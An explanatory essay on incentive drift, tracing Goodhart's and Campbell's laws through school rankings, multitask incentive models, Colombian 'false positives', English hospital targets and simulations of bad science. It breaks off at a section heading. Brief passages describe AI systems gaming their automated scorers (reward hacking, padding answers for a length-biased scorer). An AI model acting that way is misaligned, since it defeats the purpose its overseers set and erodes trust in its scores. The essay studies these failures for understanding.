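# Incentive drift: how contests in organisations and AI systems come apart from their purpose

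## What a contest is for and what it measures

Incentive drift is a gradual shift in what a contest rewards in practice, from the result its organisers want to the score that decides the contest. It can happen wherever rewards depend on a score, including among employees, firms, political parties and AI systems in training. The ranking of schools by their pupils' test results is a familiar example, and most of the vocabulary for describing incentive drift comes from it.

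When a government ranks schools, the *purpose* is to help children learn. Officials cannot observe learning directly in thousands of classrooms, so they rely on a *measure* (also called a metric or proxy), in this case the average score in a yearly test. Schools near the top attract pupils and money, while those near the bottom may lose their head teacher or close. The ranking is therefore a *contest*, an arrangement in which reward, promotion or survival depends on a score, often relative to rivals. The board that sets and marks the test is the *scorer*. In other contests, the scorer may be an auditor, a rating agency, an electoral authority or a program that checks an AI system's answers.

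A school can raise its test score by teaching better. It can also drill pupils on last year's questions, encourage the weakest to stay at home on the day of the test, or alter the answer sheets afterwards. These last three methods are *gaming*, which means raising the score in ways that do not serve the purpose of the contest. Altering answer sheets breaks a rule and drilling usually does not, but both are gaming because the school climbs the ranking while the children know no more than before. Some practice for a test also teaches the subject, so it is not always clear whether a method counts as gaming.

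It is a simplification to say that a contest has one purpose. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) observes that people want education to bring satisfaction in life, fitness for the job market, curiosity and informed citizens, and that these aims are slow to show and often conflict. If the organisers have never agreed on what they want, no measure can track it, and a complaint that the contest has drifted may really be a complaint that the measure left out someone's aim.

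### From performance measures to Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In 1956, before Goodhart's law and Campbell's law were formulated, V. F. Ridgway collected cases in the second issue of *Administrative Science Quarterly* in which a performance measure had produced wasted or harmful effort. James R. Martin, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida, summarises several of them. At a public employment service where superiors counted interviews, interviewers rushed through them and placed very few applicants in jobs. Investigators with a quota of eight cases a month chose quick cases as the month ran out and left harder and more urgent ones waiting. Ridgway did not think that adding measures would solve this, because a person who faces several has to guess how much of one to give up for another. The Air Force tried a single weighted composite, which came with low morale and antagonism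 between crews. A contest can also begin before anyone attaches a prize to the score because, as Ridgway observed, staff are likely to read even a measure introduced purely for information as a definition of what matters in the job. Later writers quote this point more than any of his others, according to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*.

The management scholar Steven Kerr described this problem in his 1975 paper "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". One of his examples was universities, which hope for good teaching but reward publication. Kerr blamed the reward system rather than the character of the people under it, who were responding sensibly to its incentives.

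The economist Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England, according to the magazine Central Banking, when he wrote in a 1975 paper that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Britain had changed its system of monetary management in 1971, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of that paper, calls the experience of running the new system troublesome. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account on a central-banking blog, describes the observation behind the remark. Central banks wanted to control inflation and needed a target they could influence more directly. Each chose the measure of the money supply that had kept the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked most extreme for the measures that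 the banks had chosen as targets. The account calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), which discusses the spread of audit in British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary for researchers, traces the sentence to a passage on examination performance. Once everybody expects a student to get a good degree, the degree becomes a poorer measure of who is good.

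Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, made a different claim in the same decade. He argued that the more a number counts in public decisions, the more pressure people will put on it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples compares the vote count in Chicago with the census. People trusted the census more, even though it had few safeguards and the vote count had elaborate ones. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on votes, while politicians had until recently not used the census figures.

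Another of Campbell's cases comes from Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, for a fee that depended on each child's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. Campbell also cited the sociologist Jerome Skolnick's account of burglars who earned lighter sentences by confessing to unsolved burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed, because each confession improved the police's rate of solved crimes. Campbell's evidence is mostly anecdotal, as he acknowledged, but the harm in these cases went well beyond a misleading statistic, since children missed lessons and false confessions probably entered the court record.

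Goodhart's and Campbell's claims differ when applied to schools. Suppose that test scores used to predict how well pupils did in later life, but stopped doing so once officials based decisions on them. Goodhart's claim concerns this loss of information. The teaching may be as good as before, since a teacher who secretly raises marks spoils the measure without changing what pupils learn. In Campbell's case, drill replaces lessons and the children learn less. A new test can restore the lost information without making up for the lessons they missed. Manheim makes much the same distinction, with Goodhart noting that inferences about a system fail when its rules change and Campbell that participants exploit the measure. The short note *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different* reports a remark by Cat Hicks that people who discuss Goodhart's law mostly mean Campbell's. Incentive drift belongs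 under Campbell's law, since it concerns what a contest does to the teaching, lending or coding it was supposed to improve.

The two laws overlap when authorities have announced a target, because those authorities want to show that they have met it. *Goodhart's law* adds that they may hold back when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the outcome. In that case, the organiser of a contest has a stake in the manipulated result as well as having chosen a poor measure.

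### Four ways in which a measure fails

"Goodhart's law" has become a label for several mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort into four.

In the *regressional* variant, selecting for a high score on an imperfect measure also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone and gets tall players who are less good than their height suggested. The simplest model is *M* = *G* + *X*, where *M* is the measure, *G* the goal and *X* random noise. If learning and luck vary equally between schools and both follow a normal distribution, a school that scores 20 points above average is, on average, only 10 points above average in learning. Every inexact measure has this effect, but it is the mildest of the four variants because the school with the highest score still has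 the highest expected learning.

The *extremal* variant arises when pursuing high scores leads into conditions where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, so the link between measured wind and storm damage changes in the worst storms. *Embedded Agency* notes that this change is harder to anticipate than the regressional error because it is abrupt.

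In the *causal* variant, the organiser's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Somebody who sites windmills by measured wind speed, and builds enough of them in one place, slows the wind below the speed that was measured. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems that learn from an automated scorer, gives a hypothetical example. Long answers may tend to be good ones because informative answers take more words. If the scorer learns this pattern, a system that learns from it will write longer answers that are no better.

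The *adversarial* variant requires a second party that has its own aims and acts on its knowledge of the measure. The standard example, which may be a legend, is the colonial government in India that paid for dead cobras and so led people to breed them. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes a better-documented case. Some electricity markets set prices by a known formula, and an owner of power plants or lines can move those prices by timing its maintenance, as the energy company Enron legally did. When the second party is an AI system, researchers call this reward hacking. The 2022 study of automated scorers left out the adversarial variant because the models it tested were too weak to manipulate their scorer.

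*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply on a discussion forum, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional one does not seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections have force. The adversarial category covers both a forger and a teacher who spends an extra week on past papers, and the problem with Goodhart's banks was not ordinary noise. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law closest to the adversarial variant, which covers most of the gaming in a contest.

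How much harm follows also depends on the kind of error in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model, *M* = *G* + *X*, and varies the distribution of *X*. If the errors are normally distributed, the law is very weak, and a higher score still indicates more merit, though less than it appears to. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, enormous errors are rare but much more common than enormous merit, and measure and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. In a school ranking, normally distributed errors resemble ordinary luck on the day of the test. Thick-tailed errors would need something like a leaked exam paper, which can raise a score much further than any teacher could. If a few schools had one, the highest scores in the ranking would be the least trustworthy.

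### Gaming and drift

The four variants describe how a measure fails under pressure, but not whether the failure grows. A teacher who passes round a leaked exam paper one spring has gamed the test, but the next year's ranking may not be affected. A steady amount of gaming is not drift either. If one school in ten cheats every year and the others are ranked on their teaching, the contest is flawed, but it still rewards the same things as it did at the start.

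Incentive drift changes what it takes to win. In an imagined version of the same ranking fifteen years later, the top schools drill from September, and other schools have copied their timetable. Young teachers have never seen a school run otherwise and think good teaching means high scores. Several head teachers of top schools sit on the committee that advises the examination board. Nobody needs to have broken a rule, and there may be less outright cheating than in the first year. Good teaching nevertheless counts for less in the ranking than it used to, and a school that relied on it alone would now lose.

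Four changes cause a contest to drift from its purpose. First, teachers have limited hours, so they shift their effort toward work that raises the score. Second, practices spread through *selection*, because the schools that use them win and stay open, and other schools copy them. Third, people begin to treat the measure as the purpose, which accounting researchers call surrogation. Fourth, contestants gain control of the scoring by influencing the scorer or the rules the scorer applies.

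A mild regressional error can accumulate over many rounds of selection, even if nobody sets out to game the contest. Some of what looks like noise in the first ranking is luck, which does not carry over to the next year. The rest comes from differences in practice, such as a school that happens to run its lessons in the format of the test. Those differences persist, and others can copy them. Manheim and Garrabrant touch on this in a footnote on evolutionary selection, where each generation descends from the states selected in the one before.

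None of the four changes is inevitable. Effort does not shift to gaming if gaming is as hard as the real work, and a gaming practice does not spread if its users fail to win. People who see the results of their work at first hand have less reason to mistake the score for the purpose, and a scorer who owes nothing to the contestants is harder for them to capture. Ridgway, in a passage reproduced in Ness Labs' *The fallacy of “what gets measured gets managed”*, called quantitative measures undoubtedly useful and warned against using them indiscriminately. Manheim lists ways to make a measure harder to game: keep it secret, randomise it, use several, or choose it after the event. Each has a drawback; secrecy, for example, undermines people's sense that the contest is fair. Campbell thought that the census and the cost-of-living index had stayed relatively free of distortion, and he wanted researchers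 to find out why. He also noted that an outside evaluator had caught the contractors in Texarkana.

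## How rewarding a measure moves effort away from the purpose

A teacher has limited time, so time spent on past papers leaves less for discussions and experiments. If her pay depends on test scores, she will shift some of her time towards the test, even if she is honest and works hard. In the best-known economic model of this shift, a flat salary can be better than pay for results, even when the employer can measure one part of the job perfectly.

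### Two tasks and one pool of effort

Earlier models of pay treated work as a single task. In these models, an employer sees output but not effort, and output depends partly on luck. A bonus for output increases effort but makes the worker's income riskier, so the best contract balances the two. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, pointed out that this theory could not explain why so many employment contracts specify a fixed wage. They argued that because most jobs consist of several tasks, a bonus changes which tasks people work on as well as how much they work.

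One of their examples was a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Suppose a teacher divides her time between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. An hour spent on one tires her as much as an hour spent on the other. She likes teaching enough to work 40 hours a week for a flat salary, but will work longer only for extra pay.

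On a flat salary, the teacher does not mind how she divides her 40 hours between basic skills and higher-order thinking. If the school asks for 20 hours of each, she will agree. The school then adds a bonus for every point on the test. Teaching higher-order thinking takes the same effort as teaching basic skills, but only basic skills earn the bonus. However small the bonus is, she gains by moving every hour to basic skills. She may also work longer, say 45 hours. If pupils need some of both kinds of teaching, the value of her work might be the square root of the product of the two numbers of hours. That value is 20 under the flat salary and zero under the bonus, even if she works longer.

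Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this result for a builder who renovates homes. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not how courteous or careful he is. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, a fixed fee is better than any bonus for punctuality. This is true even if the builder does not mind risk, so the argument no longer depends on protecting him from bad luck.

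The assumptions are strong. The builder can switch effort freely between tasks, he does a fair amount of work without a bonus, and the unmeasured work is essential. For less extreme cases, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus rate α for a worker who continues to do some of both tasks:

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ · *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ² · (*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The *C* terms describe how the worker's cost of effort curves, and the ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort falls when measured effort rises by one unit. The top of the fraction is therefore the value gained on the measured task minus the value lost on the unmeasured one. The bottom contains the worker's dislike of risk, *r*, and the noise in the measure, σ², so more noise moves the best bonus closer to zero without changing its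 sign.

Suppose an extra hour of test preparation is worth 3 and an hour of other teaching is worth 4. If the extra hour displaces half an hour of other teaching, the net value is 1 and a modest bonus makes sense. If it displaces a full hour, the net value is −1 and the school should discourage test preparation. The tasks may also help each other, as when grammar lessons make it easier to teach essay writing. In that case *C*₁₂ is negative and the school should pay a larger bonus than if the tasks were unrelated.

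An employer can also split the job. If one teacher drills basic skills and another leads discussions, a bonus for the first teacher does not draw time away from discussions. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should group easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only in the first.

Holmstrom and Milgrom support their model with evidence that other researchers had collected. Firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay. According to the model, this is because a franchisee also owns the long-term value of the restaurant and so has a motive to look after it, whereas a manager on commission could raise this year's sales by neglecting the building or the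 customers' goodwill. In the electronics industry, firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff where they found it hard to measure individual sales. Both patterns fit the model, but neither is a direct test of it. Franchisees differ from managers in other ways, and Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that contracts for home renovation may lack punctuality clauses simply because owners keep changing the design.

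The worker in this model chooses once how to divide her effort, so she shifts her hours when the bonus is introduced and not again. The model therefore explains a single shift away from the purpose but not a continuing drift. Explaining that drift requires another mechanism, such as test-focused practices spreading from winning schools to others.

### Correlation is not enough

In many contests every available measure is imperfect, so the organiser needs to know how imperfect a measure can be and still be worth using. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies contracts that pay for something other than what the employer wants. Such contracts generally fall short of the best possible incentives, even when the worker does not mind risk. How far they fall short depends on how the worker's effort affects both the measure and the employer's objective. A measure is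 useful to the extent that the actions that raise it also raise what the employer values, and in similar proportions.

In a simple example, a worker does *a* units of one task and *b* units of another, at a personal cost of (*a*² + *b*²)/2, and each unit is worth 1 to the employer. The best plan is one unit of each, which yields a value of 2 at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 1. If the measure counts only *a*, the worker does no *b*, and the net gain is at most 0.5. If it counts *a* fully and *b* at half weight, the net gain can reach 0.9. If it counts *a* but subtracts *b*, no bonus produces a net gain. In general, if one arrow represents the effects of effort on the measure and another its effects on the value, the largest achievable share of the best net gain is the squared cosine of the angle between them. Doubling every score makes no difference, because the employer can halve the bonus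 per point.

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two parameters, distortion and risk. In a school ranking, for example, test scores and learning may be closely correlated across schools because prosperous homes raise both. Since this correlation does not come from teaching, it does not show that a teacher who raises scores will also raise learning. Conversely, a test with a lot of random error may correlate poorly with learning and still direct teachers' effort well. Its drawback is risk, since teachers' pay would depend heavily on luck. A good correlation before pay is tied to scores is therefore weak evidence that paying for scores is safe.

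### When the measure leaves something out

Workers stop when more effort is no longer worth the bonus. Schools may go further if the lowest-scoring ones in a ranking are closed, and a computer program may continue until the score can't rise any higher. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens at that limit.

In their model, the world has several attributes that people value, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The measure covers only some of these attributes. Their first theorem is that if the process settles at a point where the measure is as high as possible, every attribute missing from the measure is at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources, and using them to increase an attribute in the measure would raise the measure further, so it could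 not yet have been as high as possible.

One of their examples is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but build their measure from only the first two. As the system optimises this measure, overall value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the measure includes.

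An unmeasured attribute can fall to its minimum without disaster, as a simpler example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows. The true value is the sum of two good things, *x* and *y*. Neither can be negative, and limited resources mean that 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. In a school, *x* could be tested knowledge and *y* curiosity. The table shows combinations along the resource limit, from the one with the highest true value to the one with the highest *x*.

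| Curiosity (*y*) | Highest possible tested knowledge (*x*) | True value (*x* + *y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Each further unit of curiosity that the school gives up adds less tested knowledge than the one before, and the last adds only 0.08. A school that starts at (3, 3) has a true value of 6. It can first raise *x* to 3.58 without lowering *y*, because it was not using all its resources. If it then maximises *x*, it ends near (4.25, 0) and loses more than a quarter of its original value. A school that starts at (2, 2) has a true value of only 4, so it ends at the same point with slightly more value than it started with. Maximising the measure was still a poor policy for this school, because it could have stopped at (4, 2) with a true value of 6.

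Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem uses a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For any level of true value, take the set of states that reach that level and respect the resource limit, ignoring the attributes' minimum levels. Compactness requires every such set to be compact, which means that it is closed and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must therefore eventually run out of resources or fall below the chosen level of value. The theorem states that Compactness is necessary and sufficient for the following result: optimising any incomplete measure can drive true value arbitrarily low, provided that the missing attributes can fall far enough.

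The example satisfies Compactness. If *y* could fall to −1, which might stand for an active dislike of learning, maximising *x* would lead to about (4.29, −1). The true value there is 3.29, so even the school that started at (2, 2) would end up worse off. Because *x* can never exceed 4.32, lowering the minimum of *y* further would keep reducing the true value.

Neth objects that the condition is too weak to establish actual harm. The theorem concerns what would happen if the minimum were low enough, but the minimum in the example is zero, which is high enough to save the school that starts at (2, 2). He also objects that Compactness excludes reasonable ways of assigning value, because it fails if there is any limit to how bad things can get. Yet compressing the values in the example into a range from 0 to 1 doesn't change which states are better than others. The best point is still (3.32,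 3.32), and maximising *x* still leads away from it.

He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires every state with the highest possible true value to have at least one unmeasured attribute above its minimum. Maximising the measure then cannot produce the best outcome. *Actual Balance* requires that some unmeasured attribute is above its minimum now, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the measure then leaves things worse than they were at the start. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the school starts. Actual Balance holds if the school starts at (3, 3), since no state without curiosity is worth more than 4.25, but fails if it starts at (2, 2).

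Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the first theorem already shows that the unmeasured attribute will fall to its minimum, and the condition adds only that this would be worse than the present. The condition is useful because the organiser of a contest can apply it without putting a number on the purpose. A school, for example, can ask whether it would be worse off than today if its pupils lost all curiosity, whatever happened to their scores. Neth thinks the answer will often be yes, because the world is already at least somewhat balanced.

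He also acknowledges that the results describe the long run but not how quickly the harm arrives, and that they leave out strategic behaviour. He acknowledges, too, that they assume the optimiser controls everything that matters. But teachers who insist on keeping some discussion would keep a school away from the corner of the diagram.

A harmful measure may also be unusual. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that permitting any mismatch with human values, however small, leaves room for some catastrophic measure. But the measure constructed in the proof is artificial, and the paper suggests that the most natural measures are likely to be well aligned if the permitted mismatch is small.

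Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest revising the measure as conditions change, so that at each step it covers the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. If the system does not waste resources and moves slowly enough for people to react, each step is an improvement. Neth objects that choosing those attributes requires measuring all of them, and an organiser who could do that would hardly need an incomplete measure. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things begin to get worse. This avoids the extreme outcome but depends on somebody noticing the decline, which is difficult when nobody measures what is being lost or when the loss appears only years later.

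### When the measure contains error

Errors do harm in a different way, by affecting who wins. In the earlier model of purpose plus error, *M* = *G* + *X*, nobody chooses how to spend their effort, and those with the highest *M* win. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* examines how the winners' average *G* changes as the contest becomes more selective. If purpose and error are both normally distributed, this average keeps rising, although the correlation between *M* and *G* among the top scorers falls very slowly towards zero.

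Stricter selection eventually becomes useless, though not harmful, if merit has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution. When an exponentially distributed error exceeds a given level, the expected excess is the same whatever the level. Once the pass mark is higher than merit alone could reach, good and bad contestants who pass therefore beat it by the same amount on average. Raising the pass mark further leaves the average merit of the winners unchanged.

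Power-law errors lack this property, because the higher the threshold an error has passed, the further past it the error is likely to be. Suppose the pass mark is 12 and the errors follow a power law with exponent 5. A contestant with a merit of 3 needs an error of at least 9, and those who get one have an average error of 12 and an average score of 15. A contestant with no merit needs an error of at least 12, and those who get one score 16 on average. Contestants without merit pass less often, but those who pass score higher on average. Raising the pass mark therefore removes good contestants faster than bad ones. As selection becomes more extreme, the winners' average merit rises, then drops sharply and finally returns to the average of the whole field. In this version of the model, the organiser loses the benefit of selecting, but the winners never become worse on average than contestants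 picked at random.

Even for an excellent measure, the two kinds of error have very different effects. Suppose the correlation between measure and purpose is 0.99 across all contestants. With normal errors, the paper's rough rule is that the measure remains informative among the top scorers until the contest selects about one in 50 billion. With power-law errors and a limited purpose, selecting fewer than the top 14% may already be counterproductive, according to the paper. To pick the top 1% safely in that case, the organiser would need a correlation of 0.99995.

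These results assume that errors are unrelated to merit, which is doubtful when people game the measure, since a school with good teaching, for example, has less need to cheat. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When merit and error are jointly normal and merit varies more than error, the winners' average merit still rises without limit as selection gets stricter. They call this case benign because selecting on the measure still serves the purpose, even though the measure becomes less informative among the top scorers.

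In their heavy-tailed example, large errors are more likely for contestants with little merit. As the pass mark rises, the winners' average merit falls to the lowest possible level instead of returning to the average for all contestants. It also falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent model. This is a single constructed example, but it shows that the size of the errors matters less when they are spread evenly among contestants than when the worst contestants have the largest ones.

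Extreme errors can also arise without cheating, when a contest changes the people it measures. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* simulates 100,000 versions of a content recommender, using a measure that underestimated how far users' tastes would shift towards what they had already watched. The correlation between measured and actual satisfaction was 0.8 across all versions, but the version with the highest measured satisfaction had an actual satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the version that satisfied users most. The paper describes the simulation as suggestive rather than compelling evidence.

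How often real measures have such errors remains an open question. Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that the harmful case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI systems, but they infer this from the narrow conditions required for a better outcome and don't measure any errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of the tails of real measures. In AI training, researchers have seen scores keep rising after quality has begun to fall, which fits several of these models.

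### What ranking against rivals adds

In the cases so far, contestants could raise their scores only by changing their own work. If the reward depends on rank, lowering a rival's score by a point is as good as adding a point to one's own, and it may be easier. A salesman on commission gains nothing when a colleague loses an order, but he does gain if only the year's best seller is promoted. He then has a reason to withhold a useful contact or speak badly of the colleague's work, though neither produces any sales.

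Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, tested this in an experiment with real work. Participants prepared letters and envelopes, either for a payment per piece or in a tournament with a prize for the best performer. In some sessions, they also judged one another's output, and these judgements affected pay. The tournament raised effort when participants could not sabotage one another. When they could mark each other down, they did so more in the tournament than under piece rates. They also worked less in the tournament, because they expected their rivals to undervalue their output.

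In the experiment, the scores became less accurate, and the expectation of sabotage also discouraged the honest work that the prize was supposed to encourage. The result applies most directly to workplaces where colleagues assess each other or depend on each other's help. It applies less directly to schools competing on test scores, because a school cannot easily lower the scores of a school in another town.

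### Colombian soldiers and English hospitals

The most serious documented harm from a performance measure may be the murder of Colombian civilians whom soldiers then presented as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call the victims "false positives". The army was meant to make the country safer, but it measured success by the number of guerrillas killed and rewarded units for kills. The rewards included money, leave and better prospects of promotion.

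In *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, Acemoglu and colleagues (2020) examined where these killings increased during the period of strong rewards, comparing municipalities by the rank of the officers who commanded the local brigades. Colonels hoped to become generals, so rewards for kills mattered more to their careers than to the careers of existing generals. The number of false positives rose more where colonels commanded a larger share of the brigades, and also where the local courts were weak. In places with more colonels, the courts deteriorated during the period and security did not discernibly improve, so the rewards cannot be defended on the grounds that they made people safer. The army did not assign commanders at random, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewards as cleanly as an experiment would, but career incentives explain the pattern better than the general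 brutality of the war does.

The strongest evidence that targets work comes from waiting times in the English health service. In the early 2000s, the government set maximum waits for hospital treatment, and managers who missed them risked losing their jobs. Scotland had a similar publicly funded service but did not adopt the same targets and sanctions. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper and colleagues, 2010) compared the two countries and also examined whether English hospitals under more pressure responded more strongly. It found that the targets reduced waiting times in England. It also tested for the kind of damage that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict, and found no sign that hospitals had diverted activity from less closely monitored care or that patients left hospital in worse health.

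Both governments applied strong pressure to a simple number, so the strength of the incentive cannot explain the difference. Patients want shorter hospital waits, so even a manager who cares only about the target does some good by meeting it honestly. In Colombia, a killing contributed to security only if the person was a combatant, and the reward depended on the soldiers' own report of who they had killed. Killing an unarmed civilian was also much less dangerous for them than fighting a guerrilla. Patients know how long they have waited and can complain, but the victims in Colombia could not contest the army's account, which left the courts as one of the few remaining checks.

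English hospitals may also have had room to improve. In Neth's example, a school with unused resources can raise *x* for a while without giving up any *y*, and a health service with badly organised waiting lists could likewise shorten them without neglecting other care. Further pressure on waiting times would start to harm other care once the easy improvements had run out. The study could also measure only recorded aspects of care, such as admissions and deaths. If doctors spent less time explaining a diagnosis, the loss would be hard to find in such data.

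## How repeated contests select practices that serve the measure

A contest can drift from its purpose even if nobody in it changes how they work. Suppose one school in a hundred teaches in the format of the yearly test because its founder liked short written questions. The format raises its score a little, so the school is less likely to close, and people who open new schools are more likely to imitate it. If each such school has 1.2 times as many successors as an ordinary school, the format will reach about half of all schools after 25 rounds and 99% after 50. This change continues as long as some schools still teach differently, unlike the single shift in the multitask model.

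### Laboratories that never cheat

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, apply this idea to research. Laboratories use different methods, some of which lead to more publications and therefore to more jobs and grants. Young researchers learn their methods from supervisors and successful role models, so methods that produce more publications spread. Publication counts seem to have become more important for getting a job. The evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS in 2013 had 22 publications on average, compared with 12.5 for those hired in 2005.

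The model contains 100 laboratories, all of them honest. Each has a certain *power*, which is its chance of detecting an effect that exists, and a level of *effort* between 1 and 100, which stands for the care it takes to avoid false positives. Careful work is slow, so a laboratory with effort *e* starts a study in a given time step with probability 1 − 0.2 · log₁₀ *e*. If its power is *W*, its chance of finding an effect where none exists is

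α = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*) · *e*)

In the model, only one new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish every positive new result but no negative ones. The table shows the results under these rules for laboratories with a power of 0.8 that test only new hypotheses for 1,000 time steps.

| Effort | Studies | True findings published | False findings published | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
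| 75 | 625 | 50 | 28 | 36% |
| 15 | 765 | 61 | 138 | 69% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 600 | 88% |

A laboratory with an effort of 15 publishes about two and a half times as many papers as one with an effort of 75. It also publishes slightly more true findings, because it works faster, but it publishes more than twice as many false findings as true ones.

At the end of each time step, the model draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten, and the one that has earned the most credit becomes the parent of a new laboratory. The new laboratory inherits its parent's effort, occasionally with a small random change in either direction, and no laboratory ever adjusts its own methods.

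Smaldino and McElreath started every laboratory at an effort of 75, held power at 0.8 and ran the simulation for a million steps. Average effort fell to a low level and false findings became more common. When they fixed effort and let power evolve instead, power and the false-positive rate both rose to 1, so every study supported its hypothesis. They consider this result unrealistic because no laboratory could get away with confirming every hypothesis. Falling effort is more plausible, since reviewers have trouble spotting false positives.

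Repeating other laboratories' experiments ought to expose careless work, and Smaldino and McElreath tested this remedy under very favourable conditions. Journals published every replication, and each earned half as much credit as a new finding. If a finding failed to replicate, the laboratory that published it lost 100 times the credit it had gained. Replications rose from 1% of studies to about 8%, but effort still collapsed. When half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum eventually.

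Smaldino and McElreath used a simpler version of the model, without evolution, to find out why. With enough replication, careful laboratories can score higher on average than careless ones. But some careless laboratories are lucky enough that nobody exposes their false findings, and these score highest of all. In the full model, the top scorer of ten laboratories becomes the parent, so the highest scores matter more than the average. Replication would presumably protect a field better if every competent laboratory trained about the same number of students.

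The evidence from real research is less clear than the simulation. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect. Power did not improve over those five decades, although methodologists had been calling for larger samples since 1962, so advice alone evidently did not change the practice. But power also did not decline, as the model predicts it should. It may already have been as low as journals would tolerate in 1960, or something may have stopped it from falling further. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that many scientists want to discover the truth and that many hiring committees try to judge quality, but their model includes neither.

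### An angle between the measure and the purpose

Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, builds on this model by adding contestants who care about the purpose and decide how hard to work. A contestant's work is represented by an arrow, whose length is the effort *e* and whose direction is the practice. The measure and the purpose are two axes with an angle *g* between them. The practice angle θ is zero for a practice that serves only the measure, and equals *g* for one that serves the purpose as directly as possible. The contestant then produces:

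measured output = *e* · cos θ

purpose output = *e* · cos(*g* − θ)

Suppose *g* is 45° and two contestants each put in an effort of 10. The one who serves only the measure scores 10 and contributes 7.07 to the purpose. The one who serves only the purpose scores 7.07 and contributes 10, so the more useful contestant loses. She would have to raise her effort to 14.14 to tie. The cost of effort in the model rises with the square of effort, so her cost would then be twice her rival's.

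The quality of the measure is cos *g*, the share of the best possible output toward the purpose that remains when a contestant serves only the measure. It is 1 for a perfect measure and 0.71 at 45°. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, gives 0.5 at 45°, but its own formula yields 0.71. At 90° the quality is zero, and work that serves only the measure contributes nothing to the purpose. Beyond 90° such work harms the purpose, so contestants who work harder for the score do more harm.

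The standard simulation has 100 contestants, who start with random practices between the two axes. In each round, they see one another's scores and adjust their effort. They weigh the burden of effort against their position relative to a cut-off score and, in some runs, against the satisfaction of serving the purpose. The simulation follows prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses, so falling short of the cut-off affects contestants 2.25 times as strongly as exceeding it by the same amount.

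A fixed share of contestants, called the intensity of competition, falls below the cut-off each round. Each loser then has a 10% chance of leaving permanently and being replaced by a newcomer, who copies the practice angle of a randomly chosen winner with a typical error of 2°. Newcomers do not inherit talent, the trait that makes effort easier. A contest can therefore retain talented people, but only practices accumulate across generations.

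### Intense competition speeds up the drift
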